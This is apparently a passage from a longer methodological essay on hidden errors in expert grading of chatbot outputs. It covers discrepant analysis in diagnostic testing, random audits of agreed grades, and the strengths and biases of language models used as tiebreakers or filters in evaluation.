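A factual error in a chatbot's medical answer is easier to miss than a gap in a proof. A careful referee usually notices the gap because the next line does not follow from the one before. The medical error may be a single phrase in an otherwise correct paragraph, and the rest of the answer still makes sense. If every grader misses it, their grades match, nobody calls an adjudicator, and the error enters the reference standard as a correct statement.

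### Six agreed errors in 1,741 sections

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how often this happens. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of these, the chatbot was told to include a factual error. They split each answer into sections at its line breaks. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then marked each section that stated a wrong fact or conveyed the wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency.

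Several annotators checked 1,741 sections that made a claim, and they all agreed on 1,339 of them (77%). They all saw an error in only six of those. On the other 402 sections, at least one annotator saw an error and at least one did not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15.

GPT-5 then read the same material, with instructions that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. It still flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had found an error, though some of these had only one annotator. These went to adjudication with the 402 split sections, 35 that probably held a planted error nobody had found, and 8 that the annotators had flagged and GPT-5 had not. Both general practitioners and professional fact-checkers judged all 834, and the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence.

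The physicians found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. A single annotator had caught 21% of the errors by the physicians' verdicts and 20% by the fact-checkers' verdicts. But when an annotator reported an error, the physicians upheld it 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75%. So when the annotators split, usually one of them had found a real error that the others missed.

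Medical professionals caught fewer errors than the students and AI researchers did, so using only professionals would not have solved the problem. One possible reason is that Cecil and Freedman asked only the students and researchers to consult at least one source.

The annotators also rated each answer's overall accuracy from 1 to 3, which hid even more errors. Most of the longer answers with a perfect average rating contained at least one section with an error.

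### How 2% precision became 90%

Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5's flags against three reference standards. Precision is the share of flagged sections that are errors under the reference standard, and recall is the share of errors under that standard that GPT-5 flagged.

| Reference standard | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all annotators agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
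| Agreed sections plus the physicians' verdicts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| Agreed sections plus the fact-checkers' verdicts | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5's flags are the same in every row. The first reference contains only six errors, and GPT-5 flagged five of them. Its precision of 2% means that it flagged about 250 sections, and about 245 of those flags counted as false alarms because the annotators had agreed that the sections contained no errors. The adjudicators then read those sections and upheld most of the flags. The adjudicated references also include the split sections, about half of which GPT-5 had flagged. A developer who trusted the unanimous labels would have rejected GPT-5 as a poor detector.

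Adjudicating only the sections on which the annotators disagreed would have missed about two fifths of the errors that the physicians confirmed, by a rough estimate from the published percentages. Those errors were in sections that every annotator had passed.

Even the adjudicated references are probably incomplete. About a thousand sections that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged were counted as correct, and nobody reread them. When Cecil and Freedman ran the same GPT-5 prompt nine more times, its median precision against the physicians' reference fell from 90% to 82% and its recall from 71% to 67%. A new run loses precision whenever it flags a section that no adjudicator has read, even if the error is real, so the reference is most complete for the run that helped build it.

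### How far to trust the adjudicators

Nearly every section in the pool was included because a person or GPT-5 had suspected an error. The pool had no ordinary sections for comparison, so an adjudicator who always answered "error" would have looked much like a careful one.

Two physicians judged 114 of the sections. Both found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and they disagreed on 22. They agreed 81% of the time, but chance alone would produce 80%, so alpha is only 0.05. In 26 judgments a physician found no error, and the other physician agreed in 4 of them (15%). Physicians found no error in 11% of all judgments, so when one found no error, it barely raised the chance that the other would find none. Fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15. Alpha would probably be higher in a pool with more error-free sections.

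The comments may also have swayed the physicians. They first judged each section without comments, then read what the annotators and GPT-5 had written about it and could change a verdict of "no error" or "needs research". They found an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments, including a major error in 35%, and in 85% afterwards. Annotators commented only on sections they thought were wrong, and an error verdict at either step counted, so the comments could only increase the number of errors found.

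The main finding holds despite this objection. If we discard every error that a physician found only after reading the comments, but keep every error that the annotators caught, the annotators' recall rises from 21% to at most about 28%.

Some of the missed errors were also outside the annotators' guidelines, which did not ask them to check references or look for missing information. About a fifth of the sections with confirmed errors had comments about citations, and about a fifth had comments about missing information.

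Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an older set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original labels had passed, and physicians found errors in 51 of them (78%). Some errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, while others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. The physicians again reviewed only flagged sections, so the 78% may be too high.

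### What perfect adjudication of splits leaves behind

Suppose that two graders each miss a share q of the real errors, and that their misses have correlation r. The share that both miss is

q² + r × q(1 − q)

If each grader catches 60% of the errors, q is 0.4. The table assumes that an adjudicator then settles every split correctly.

| Correlation between misses | Both catch the error | Graders split | Both miss the error | Errors found after adjudication |
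|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 34% | 23% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 19% | 30% | 70% |

Even a skilled adjudicator can't correct the errors in the fourth column, because the adjudicator never sees them. As the correlation rises, the graders disagree less often and the grading looks more reliable, but more errors go undetected. Cecil and Freedman's annotators caught about 21% of errors. Two independent graders with that detection rate would both miss 62% of the errors.

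Graders' misses can be correlated even if the graders never talk, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and each grader catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each grader catches 30%. Each grader catches 60% overall, but two graders both miss 25%, a correlation of nearly 0.4 between their misses. Adding a third grader reduces the share that everyone misses to 17%, compared with 6% if the misses were independent.

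When two graders tend to miss the same errors, the overlap between the errors they catch gives too low an estimate of how many both missed. The estimate uses the method by which ecologists estimate a fish population, marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose there are 100 real errors and each grader catches 60. If the graders work independently, both catch 36 and each catches another 24 alone. The estimated number that both missed is 24 × 24 / 36 = 16, which is correct. But if the correlation is 0.3, both catch 43 and each catches about 17 alone. The same formula then gives about 7, when the true number is 23. The grades alone don't show whether the estimate is too low, and the only way to find out is to read some of the agreed items again.

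### Discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories argued about this problem in the 1990s. New DNA tests for chlamydia seemed better than the existing reference method, cell culture. Culture misses many infections, so when a new test found them, they looked like false positives. Laboratories responded with *discrepant analysis*. They ran an extra test on the samples where the new test and the culture disagreed, corrected the culture result if the extra test contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996), published in *The Lancet*, criticized the technique.

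In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 70 of the infections and gives no false positives. The DNA test detects 90% of infections, whether or not culture detects them, and gives false positives for 1% of uninfected patients. The laboratory uses a perfect test to recheck the 36 samples that were positive on the DNA test but negative in culture.

| DNA test | True value | Measured against culture | After rechecking the 36 samples |
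|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients it detects (sensitivity) | 90% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Healthy patients it clears (specificity) | 99% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

Rechecking corrects the specificity but inflates the sensitivity, because the three infected patients that both tests missed count as healthy. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defended the technique but reached a similar conclusion. It found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than with culture alone, but that the accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture was ever falsely positive. In the example, if culture wrongly flagged just 0.5% of healthy patients, the sensitivity after rechecking would be 88.7%, which is too low. The bias can therefore go either way, but *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*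 found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using results that have been corrected only where two tests disagree, and gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them (95.9%). A reference test matches the new test on eight of the other nine, and correcting the older test's results for those eight raises the agreement to 219 (99.5%). But both tests are wrong on 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree. In the corrected table, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases (97.8%), although it actually detects 44 of 51 (86.3%).

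As with the orthodontic software, rechecking only the disputes cannot lower the new test's score. The FDA points out that even settling them by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, to about 98% in this example.

Researchers kept using the technique after it was criticized. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a test for a bacterium that causes pneumonia had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%, and both rose to 100% after the laboratory retested only the disputed samples. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* reports sensitivities of 99% to 100% for chlamydia and gonorrhea after the same kind of correction. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the technique because it is biased. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes a better approach, reporting what an investigation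 of the disagreements found but leaving the original performance figures unchanged.

### The same bias in AI evaluations

A developer who rechecks only the items on which a model disagrees with the human labels is doing discrepant analysis. Suppose the model is right on a share a of yes-or-no items and the human labels on a share h, with independent errors. If a perfect adjudicator settles the disagreements, then

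measured accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − h)

The second term is the share of items that the model and the labels both get wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, the model scores 84% when their errors are independent and 89% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Leaving the labels uncorrected would instead understate the model's accuracy, giving a score of 68% with independent errors. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found the same pattern in a simulation, though this was a single run with 100 documents. The simulated model found 77% of relevant documents, but it scored 63% against the human labels and 79% after correction.

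The Thai eye-screening study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, measured the size of this bias. When the algorithm and the local grader gave a photograph the same grade, the study accepted that grade. Retina specialists graded a random 5% of these photographs (1,250) and agreed with the accepted grade on whether the patient had moderate or worse disease 96.2% of the time. The researchers then calculated what the results would have been if the specialists had graded every photograph.

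| Moderate-or-worse disease | Shared grades taken as correct | Adjusted with the 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's sensitivity | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Local graders' sensitivity | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Algorithm's specificity | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| Local graders' specificity | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The algorithm's lead over the graders survived, but its sensitivity fell by more than 10 points. The study's abstract gives only the higher figures.

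A small error rate among agreed items can matter this much because healthy eyes far outnumber diseased ones. Suppose that 10,000 photographs include 1,000 known cases, and an algorithm catches 970 of them. The algorithm and the graders agree that the other 9,000 photographs show healthy eyes. If 1% of those 9,000 are actually diseased, the algorithm has missed 90 more cases, and its sensitivity falls from 97% to 89%.

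Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-labeled two benchmarks that test whether a model can spot unsupported statements in summaries of news articles. They compared the original labels with the answers of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept a label when all three matched. Otherwise, two of the researchers re-judged the case after seeing the original label and the models' reasons. After the re-labeling, the models' accuracy was 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points higher. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that a single round of human labels may be insufficient for this kind of task.

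In the smaller benchmark, all three labels matched on 194 of 235 summaries. Settling the other 41 by coin toss would have given either model an expected accuracy of 91.3%. GPT-5 Mini rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, which is below that figure, so its gain is not evidence that the benchmark had underestimated it. Gemini rose from 87.7% to 96.2% because the final labels matched its answer in 32 of the 41 conflicts. That is well beyond chance, but the adjudicators had read Gemini's arguments before they decided.

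When the two adjudicators could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of the five votes came from the models under test. The FDA warns against any reference standard that uses the results of the test being evaluated, because such a standard tends to favor that test.

Disagreement with a model can also decide which items enter a benchmark. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a test of whether models can infer a speaker's attributes from text, over-sampled items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. People then relabeled the items, and the first annotators did not see Claude's answers. *WhoSaidIt* still advises caution in reading Claude's score. The direction of the bias is unclear here, because the sample over-represents Claude's mistakes but leaves out many of the errors that Claude shared with the old labels.

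### Auditing the agreed items

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only the disagreements. The estimate also requires checking at least some of the agreements against the best available standard. An evaluator can do this for graded AI outputs in four steps.

1. After the first two graders finish, software separates the split items from the agreed ones and draws a random sample of the agreed ones.
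2. It shuffles the sample in with the split items and removes all grades, names and comments.
3. Adjudicators grade the whole batch without knowing which items are which.
4. The adjudicators' grades settle the split items. The share of sampled items that they overturn is an estimate of the error rate among all agreed items.

The graders' comments have to be removed because only criticized sections have them. Shuffling disputed items with agreed ones matters because an adjudicator will look harder for a fault in an item they know is disputed, and may skim one they know the graders agreed on.

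Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, took 32 eyes for which screening software and human graders in London had disagreed about whether a referral was needed. They mixed these with 48 control eyes on which the software and the graders had agreed, and showed all 80 in random order to 25 graders from other screening programs. They counted an eye as needing a referral if at least 8 of the 11 most senior graders thought it did, and as not needing one if 3 or fewer did. They excluded four of the 32 disputed eyes from the analysis because they fell in between. The median grader took 2.6 hours to grade all 80 eyes, so the 48 controls added about an hour and a half. Goatman and colleagues used the controls to disguise the disputed eyes, but a random sample of agreed eyes could also have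 provided an estimate of the errors that the software and the graders shared.

### The estimate and its margin

Suppose two graders check 1,000 chatbot answers for errors. They split on 230 and both pass the other 770. The adjudicators find real errors in 150 of the 230 splits. They also read a random 100 of the 770 agreed answers and find errors in 8. With N agreed items, n audited and a share p found wrong,

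estimated errors = N × p = 770 × 0.08 ≈ 62

margin = 1.96 × N × √[p(1 − p)/(n − 1) × (1 − n/N)] ≈ 38

The last factor in the margin adjusts for the audit covering a good part of the 770. The simple formula gives a range of 24 to 100 hidden errors. With only eight errors in the sample, the uncertainty is lopsided, and Wilson's method, which allows for this, gives about 33 to 111.

Without the audit, the evaluator would report errors in 150 of 1,000 answers, or 15%. With it, the estimate is 212, or 21%, with a range of 18% to 26%. The audit can also correct the measured recall of an LLM judge. If the judge flagged 120 of the 150 errors in answers the graders disagreed on, its recall appears to be 80% from those errors alone. If it also flagged 2 of the 8 errors found in the audit, and each audited answer represents 7.7 answers the graders agreed on, its estimated recall is (120 + 15.4) / (150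 + 61.6), or 64%.

If an audit of 100 agreed grades finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is 23 of the 770.

The adjudicators' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If only 3% of the agreed answers contain an error, but the adjudicators wrongly find fault with 5% of the sound ones, they would overturn about 8 of the 100 audited answers, 5 of them wrongly. This is a serious risk, given how little Cecil and Freedman's physicians agreed with one another. The evaluator can have another adjudicator read the 8 overturned answers, mixed with 8 upheld ones. If the two adjudicators' false alarms are independent, these 16 extra readings would remove nearly all of them.

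An evaluator who knows where errors are likely can audit those items more heavily and then weight the results. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, did this with a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce software vulnerabilities. In two separate rounds, a language model checked each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks for inconsistent materials. The rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107. Because two rounds of the same model could make the same mistake, reviewers blindly checked 90 of the agreed labels and corrected 2 (2.2%). Weighting each group of tasks by its true size gave an estimated error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 of the 1,400.

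A language model can also flag suspicious items among those the graders agreed on, as GPT-5 did for Cecil and Freedman, but it is still necessary to check a random sample of the items it doesn't flag.

### What the audit costs

| Plan for 1,000 answers | Expert readings | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, then adjudicate the 230 splits | 2,230 | Unknown |
| The same, plus an audit of 100 agreed answers | 2,330 | Estimated at 62, of which 8 are corrected |
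| A third reading of everything | 3,000 | Nearly all corrected, if the third reader is reliable |

The audit adds less than 5% to the cost of adjudicating only the answers on which the graders disagreed. At ten minutes per reading and the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid their physicians, the 100 audited answers would cost about $2,200, and reading all 770 would cost about $16,700.

Settling splits takes more work as the number of items grows, as on the Pennsylvania essays, but an audit takes barely any more. With 7,700 agreed answers instead of 770, an audit of 100 would still estimate the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. Narrowing that margin takes a larger audit, and auditing 300 of the 770 would cut it to about 2.4 points.

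An evaluator comparing two models should audit the answers that graders agree on for both models, because one model's errors may be harder to notice than the other's. A model that writes fluently and confidently could have fewer answers that graders disagree on and more errors that they all miss.

An audit is enough to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. Someone who needs the right grade on every item, for example to train an LLM judge, would also have to find the roughly 54 hidden errors left among the 670 answers that nobody reread. That would take about 12 readings per error, compared with about 1.5 for each error that the adjudicators found among the splits.

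## Language models as tiebreakers and as filters for expert review

A third expert opinion is slow and expensive, so evaluators may want a language model to give it instead. A model can play three roles in expert grading.

| Role | When the model matters | Who sets the final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tiebreaker | Two experts have split | The model |
| Check on one expert | The model's grade differs from the expert's | A second expert |
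| Filter | Several models disagree, or one has low confidence | Experts for the items they receive, models for the rest |

A language model used as a tiebreaker is applied only to items on which two qualified people disagreed, and these are usually the hardest. When it is used as a check or filter, it is applied to every item, but it can let an error through without any expert noticing.

### A program that checks one reader

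Testing agencies have used computers to check human scores for years. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, ETS has had one person and a program called e-rater score each essay. If the two scores are close, the human score stands. If they are not, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. The program's score is never included in the final score, so its mistakes do harm only when the first reader makes similar ones and no second person reads the essay.

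The same design can work for a yes-or-no criterion. Suppose each expert is right on 85% of items, a model is right on 75%, and their errors are independent.

| Procedure | Expert readings per item | Correct final grades |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1 | 85% |
| One expert and a model, with a second expert if they differ | 1.33 | 91% |
| Two experts, with a third if they differ | 2.26 | 94% |

The model provides about two thirds of the gain for about a quarter of the extra expert time. But if the model's errors correlate at 0.4 with the first expert's, the 91% falls to 87%, because the two then make many of the same mistakes and nobody calls the second expert in those cases.

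### Two model judges, and a third when they differ

Some evaluators use models for every step. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a method later renamed CLEV (Consensus via Lightweight Efficient Voting). Two inexpensive models judge whether an answer is true or false, and their verdict is final if they agree. Otherwise, a third model judges the answer without seeing their verdicts, and the majority verdict is final.

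Badshah and Sajjad used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5 as the third. They tested the judges on four models' answers to five sets of factual questions, using the majority vote of three graduate students as the standard. In each of the 16 comparisons they tabulate, the three-judge method agreed with the students better than any single model judge did, with a kappa between 0.68 and 0.99.

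However, the judges had the correct answer and needed to recognize that "atomic bomb" means the same as "nuclear weapon", which is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot's advice about a feverish baby is safe. Also, nobody reviews an answer that the first two models both misjudge.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, adapted CLEV to the harder task of labeling each of 257 research papers with all the concerns about evaluation it raised, from a list of 22. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 independently labeled every paper and chose identical sets of labels for 217 (84.4%, kappa 0.835). GPT-6 Astra settled the other 40 after reading each paper and both models' labels and summaries. It could accept either set of labels or write a new one, so this was informed adjudication rather than a vote.

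The researchers then checked all 257 papers against the source text, including the 217 on which the models had agreed. This is the right safeguard, since it can find errors that both models made. But the checkers started from the models' labels, and people readily accepted a model's suggested labels in the experiment with 410 online workers. Checking a random 30 papers without seeing any labels would have shown whether the researchers did the same.

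### Accepting confident verdicts and passing on the rest

A single model can also act as a filter if its confidence helps predict whether its verdict is correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. If the largest probability reaches a threshold, that verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger and far more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, judges the item without seeing JEV's verdict.

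JEV judges each pair of responses in both orders, and the system averages the two probabilities. Suppose JEV gives response A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.89 when A comes second. The average is 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. If the second figure were 0.70, the average would be 0.825 and the pair would go to GPT-6.

| Test | Pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
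|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mostly ordinary preferences) | 1,340 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (hard questions with correct answers) | 270 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two further sets of hard questions | 570 | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combination roughly matched GPT-6 everywhere, but it saved much less on hard questions, because JEV's confidence was low on most of them. An evaluator who replaced GPT-6 with human experts would also save less on hard questions. At the JudgeBench rate, the experts would still have to read 650 of every 1,000 items.

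The threshold has to come from labeled examples of the same kind of task. Li and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept the loss of accuracy relative to GPT-6 within two points, but tested the rule in two versions. One used the observed loss, and the other used a pessimistic estimate of it:

mean difference − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here each difference is −1 if only GPT-6 was right, +1 if only the combination was right and 0 otherwise, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of labeled items. If the combination loses 2 items out of 100 and gains none, the observed loss is exactly two points, so the first version accepts the threshold. The pessimistic estimate is a loss of 4.3 points, so the second version requires a stricter threshold. In simulations on 1,850 pairs, the first version chose a threshold that lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials.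 The second version did so in about 5% of trials when it had about 100 labeled items.

JEV's confidence was less reliable where style could mislead it. When the worse answer was more elaborately written, 7.9% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 3.0% when the two answers had the same style. The method failed on general chatbot responses with no reference text, where JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched only 54% to 56% of the human labels but had an average confidence above 0.9. No confidence threshold can separate good verdicts from bad ones there, and answers without a reference are the kind that evaluators most often need experts to grade.

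### What people found in the disputed items

Li and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark labels were right. From a subset of 990 items, they took all 163 on which JEV or GPT-6 contradicted the label and added 20 on which both matched it. A team member graded these 183 items without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts.

| Benchmark | JEV and GPT-6 differed | Person sided with GPT-6 | Person sided with JEV | Undecided |
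|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| JudgeBench | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| HaluEval (is the answer supported by the evidence?) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

On another 55 items, both models contradicted the label. On HaluEval, the person sided with the models on 24 of 26 such items, so most of these apparent model errors were mistakes in the benchmark. On JudgeBench, the person sided with the models on only 1 of 15. A label that two strong models reject is worth having an expert recheck, but it is not necessarily wrong.

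The researchers planned for a second person to grade all 183 items but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author decided the 39 items on which Claude and the first person differed. Claude was therefore a check on one expert, like e-rater. It was a sensible choice because it belonged to neither of the model families being compared, though Li and colleagues warn that it may share weaknesses with the models under study. On RewardBench, Claude agreed with the person only 58% of the time (kappa 0.29), so the author decided many of those grades.

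### Sending experts the items on which six models disagree

Expert time goes further when an expert's answer can improve the instructions for thousands of other items. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had written a codebook, a set of definitions for labeling tutoring strategies, and spent six months improving it in weekly meetings. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six language models use it to label 6,595 utterances. They scored the disagreement on each utterance as

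D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of the models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six choose different labels. A five-to-one vote scores 0.25, a three-to-three vote 0.39 and a two-two-two vote 0.61.

The experts then gave one of three kinds of feedback on the utterances with strong disagreement. They edited a model's proposed changes to the codebook, answered a model's questions about the unclear rules, or labeled the disputed utterances and explained their reasons. A model used the answers or labels to rewrite the codebook. To compare the resulting codebooks, the researchers had several models label a test set with each one and counted how often the combined labels matched the experts' consensus.

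| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The experts' own, after six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from the experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from the experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The codebook that used labels and reasons took only a few extra hours of expert work. Experts gave the most useful guidance when they judged particular cases, perhaps because they easily forget awkward cases when asked about a rule in general. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert input did worse than the original codebook, so the experts' judgments seem to have been needed.

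The comparison tests how well models follow a codebook. The experts' version may have worked better for people who had attended the weekly meetings. Even with the best codebook, 35% of the labels were wrong, presumably including some on which all six models agreed.

Surface features barely predicted which HealthBench answers would divide physicians. Disagreement among models applying the same rubric is promising because it may reveal an unclear criterion before any physician has read an answer. For example, if six models disagree about whether a closing offer to calculate a dose counts as asking for the baby's weight, the physician who wrote the criterion can settle the question for every answer.

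### How models do where people disagree

A tiebreaker has to judge well the items on which people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional script writers. Models wrote alternative replies, and five people rated each one, partly by comparing it with the writer's own. The researchers measured how often a language-model judge matched the most common human score.

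| Agreement among the five people | People who gave the winning score | Judge's match, five-point scale | Judge's match, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gave the same score | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four did | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five did | 100% | 63% | 93% |

A tiebreaker would receive items only from the first two rows, because two people chosen from a unanimous five never disagree. The 93% is therefore irrelevant to that use. The judge's poor performance on the first two rows may be partly due to the weak standard, since a score can count as correct when two people out of five share it. Even so, an evaluator who tested a model on clear cases would greatly overestimate its performance on items that split the graders.

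Models can also be biased toward one verdict. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether they can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using expert judgments of 327 proposals. With ordinary instructions, the models on average approved 91% of the proposals that experts rated highly and 65% of those that experts rated low. More aggressive instructions raised the share of low-rated proposals that the models rejected from 35% to 85%, but mostly by making the models harsher in general. The wording of the instructions could therefore decide most of the ties.

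Model judges are also weak at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, altered clinical notes and tested whether model judges scored the flawed note below the correct one. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. If two physicians disagreed because one noticed that the fever answer leaves out the warning about very young babies, such a model would do little better than chance at settling the disagreement.

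A small result from the same study points the other way. Fox and colleagues built a second check that lists the facts in the doctor's conversation with the patient and looks for each one in the note. On the ten notes where this check and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician agreed with the new check every time. So a model can be dependable on disputed items if it has specific facts to look for. But the disputes were between two automated checks, not two physicians, and the physician was a co-author of the study. With only ten notes, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

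### Models that judge research

The TASTE benchmark is a closer test of a tiebreaker on questions of judgment. Models have to pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 55 of 92 pairs (60%), compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 26. The pairs are also easier than those graders actually split on, because the benchmark leaves out doubtful pairs.

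### When a tiebreaker is better than no tiebreaker

Suppose two experts grade 1,000 answers as met or not met and disagree on 230. For each disagreement, the evaluator can toss a coin, let a tiebreaker decide, or record the split and count it as half a point. We can compare these options by the squared difference between the recorded grade and the correct one, where met is 1 and not met is 0. The error is 0 for a right grade, 1 for a wrong grade, and always 0.25 for half a point.

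| Treatment of the 230 splits | Right | Wrong | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 115 | 115 | 0.50 |
| Tiebreaker that is right 60% of the time | 138 | 92 | 0.40 |
| Split recorded as half a point | – | – | 0.25 |
| Tiebreaker that is right 77% of the time | 177 | 53 | 0.23 |

A tiebreaker that is right with probability p has an average squared error of 1 − p, so it beats recording the split, which has an error of 0.25, only if p is above 75%. A model with Fable 5's 60% accuracy on TASTE would settle 23 more items correctly than a coin flip, but it would also replace 92 split grades with wrong grades that look certain. Even a tiebreaker with the human accuracy of 77% would barely improve on recording the split.

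If the tiebreaker is right 60% of the time, the evaluator can do better by recording its "met" votes as 0.6 and its "not met" votes as 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. The average squared error is then p(1 − p), where p is the tiebreaker's accuracy, or 0.24 at 60% and 0.18 at 77%. This is never worse than always recording half a point, and it is much better when the tiebreaker is accurate. When every item needs a single yes or no, as in training an LLM judge, the tiebreaker's verdict is still better than a coin flip.

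The calculation assumes that mistakes in either direction are equally likely. If half of the 230 split answers were truly sound, a model with the approval rates from SoundnessBench would approve about 179 of them (78%) instead of 115. It would be right 63% of the time but would raise the developer's overall score by more than six points. Flipping a coin would settle fewer items correctly but would leave the overall score unbiased.

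To use the table, an evaluator needs to measure p on splits, because accuracy on all items is usually higher. Several experts could settle 100 randomly chosen splits, and the evaluator could compare the model's verdicts with theirs. By the pessimistic formula that Li and colleagues used, the model would have to match at least 82 of the 100 before the evaluator could be reasonably sure that p is above 75%. If the experts cannot settle those splits, p has no clear meaning, and the evaluator should keep both grades.

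### Shared errors and family ties

Using several models does not protect against errors that they all make. Li and colleagues cite research showing that different models' errors are substantially correlated, and their own data include an extreme case. JEV gave a probability of 1 to its verdict on 2,332 items and contradicted the label on about 50. On all but 2 of the 2,332, GPT-6 and JEV either both matched the label or both contradicted it. Some of those labels were surely mistaken, but any real errors that both models made would have passed both the confidence threshold and the stronger judge. Models can find errors that people overlook, as GPT-5 did in the medical answers, but the items that a filter does not send to experts still need a random audit.

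The problem is worse when the tiebreaker comes from the same family as the model under test. Suppose a model omits the warning about very young babies because it has learned to treat any fever as minor. A tiebreaker trained on much the same data will probably miss the omission too and agree with the physician who passed the answer. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer doesn't help, because the error comes from a shared gap in knowledge rather than favoritism.

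Li and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues also cite studies in which model judges preferred their own answers or text like their own. Experts split on 22.5% of the answers in HealthBench. At that rate, a tiebreaker that passes its own family's disputed answers ten percentage points more often than a rival's would raise its family's score by more than two points relative to the rival's, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

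The same conflict arises when the adjudicator wrote one of the competing labels. Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, had three models mark the opinions in product and restaurant reviews, then had the best of the three combine the results. They note that this may introduce self-selection bias, as it can when a senior human annotator settles disputes over their own labels.

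An evaluator who uses a model as a tiebreaker should choose one from a developer with no system in the comparison. The model should judge each pair of outputs in both orders, without seeing the names of the experts or the systems. If every capable model belongs to a family under test, the evaluator can have one model from each family vote and check whether each family's votes favor its own system. The evaluator should store the model votes in a separate column beside the experts' two grades, so that anyone can recalculate the scores without them.
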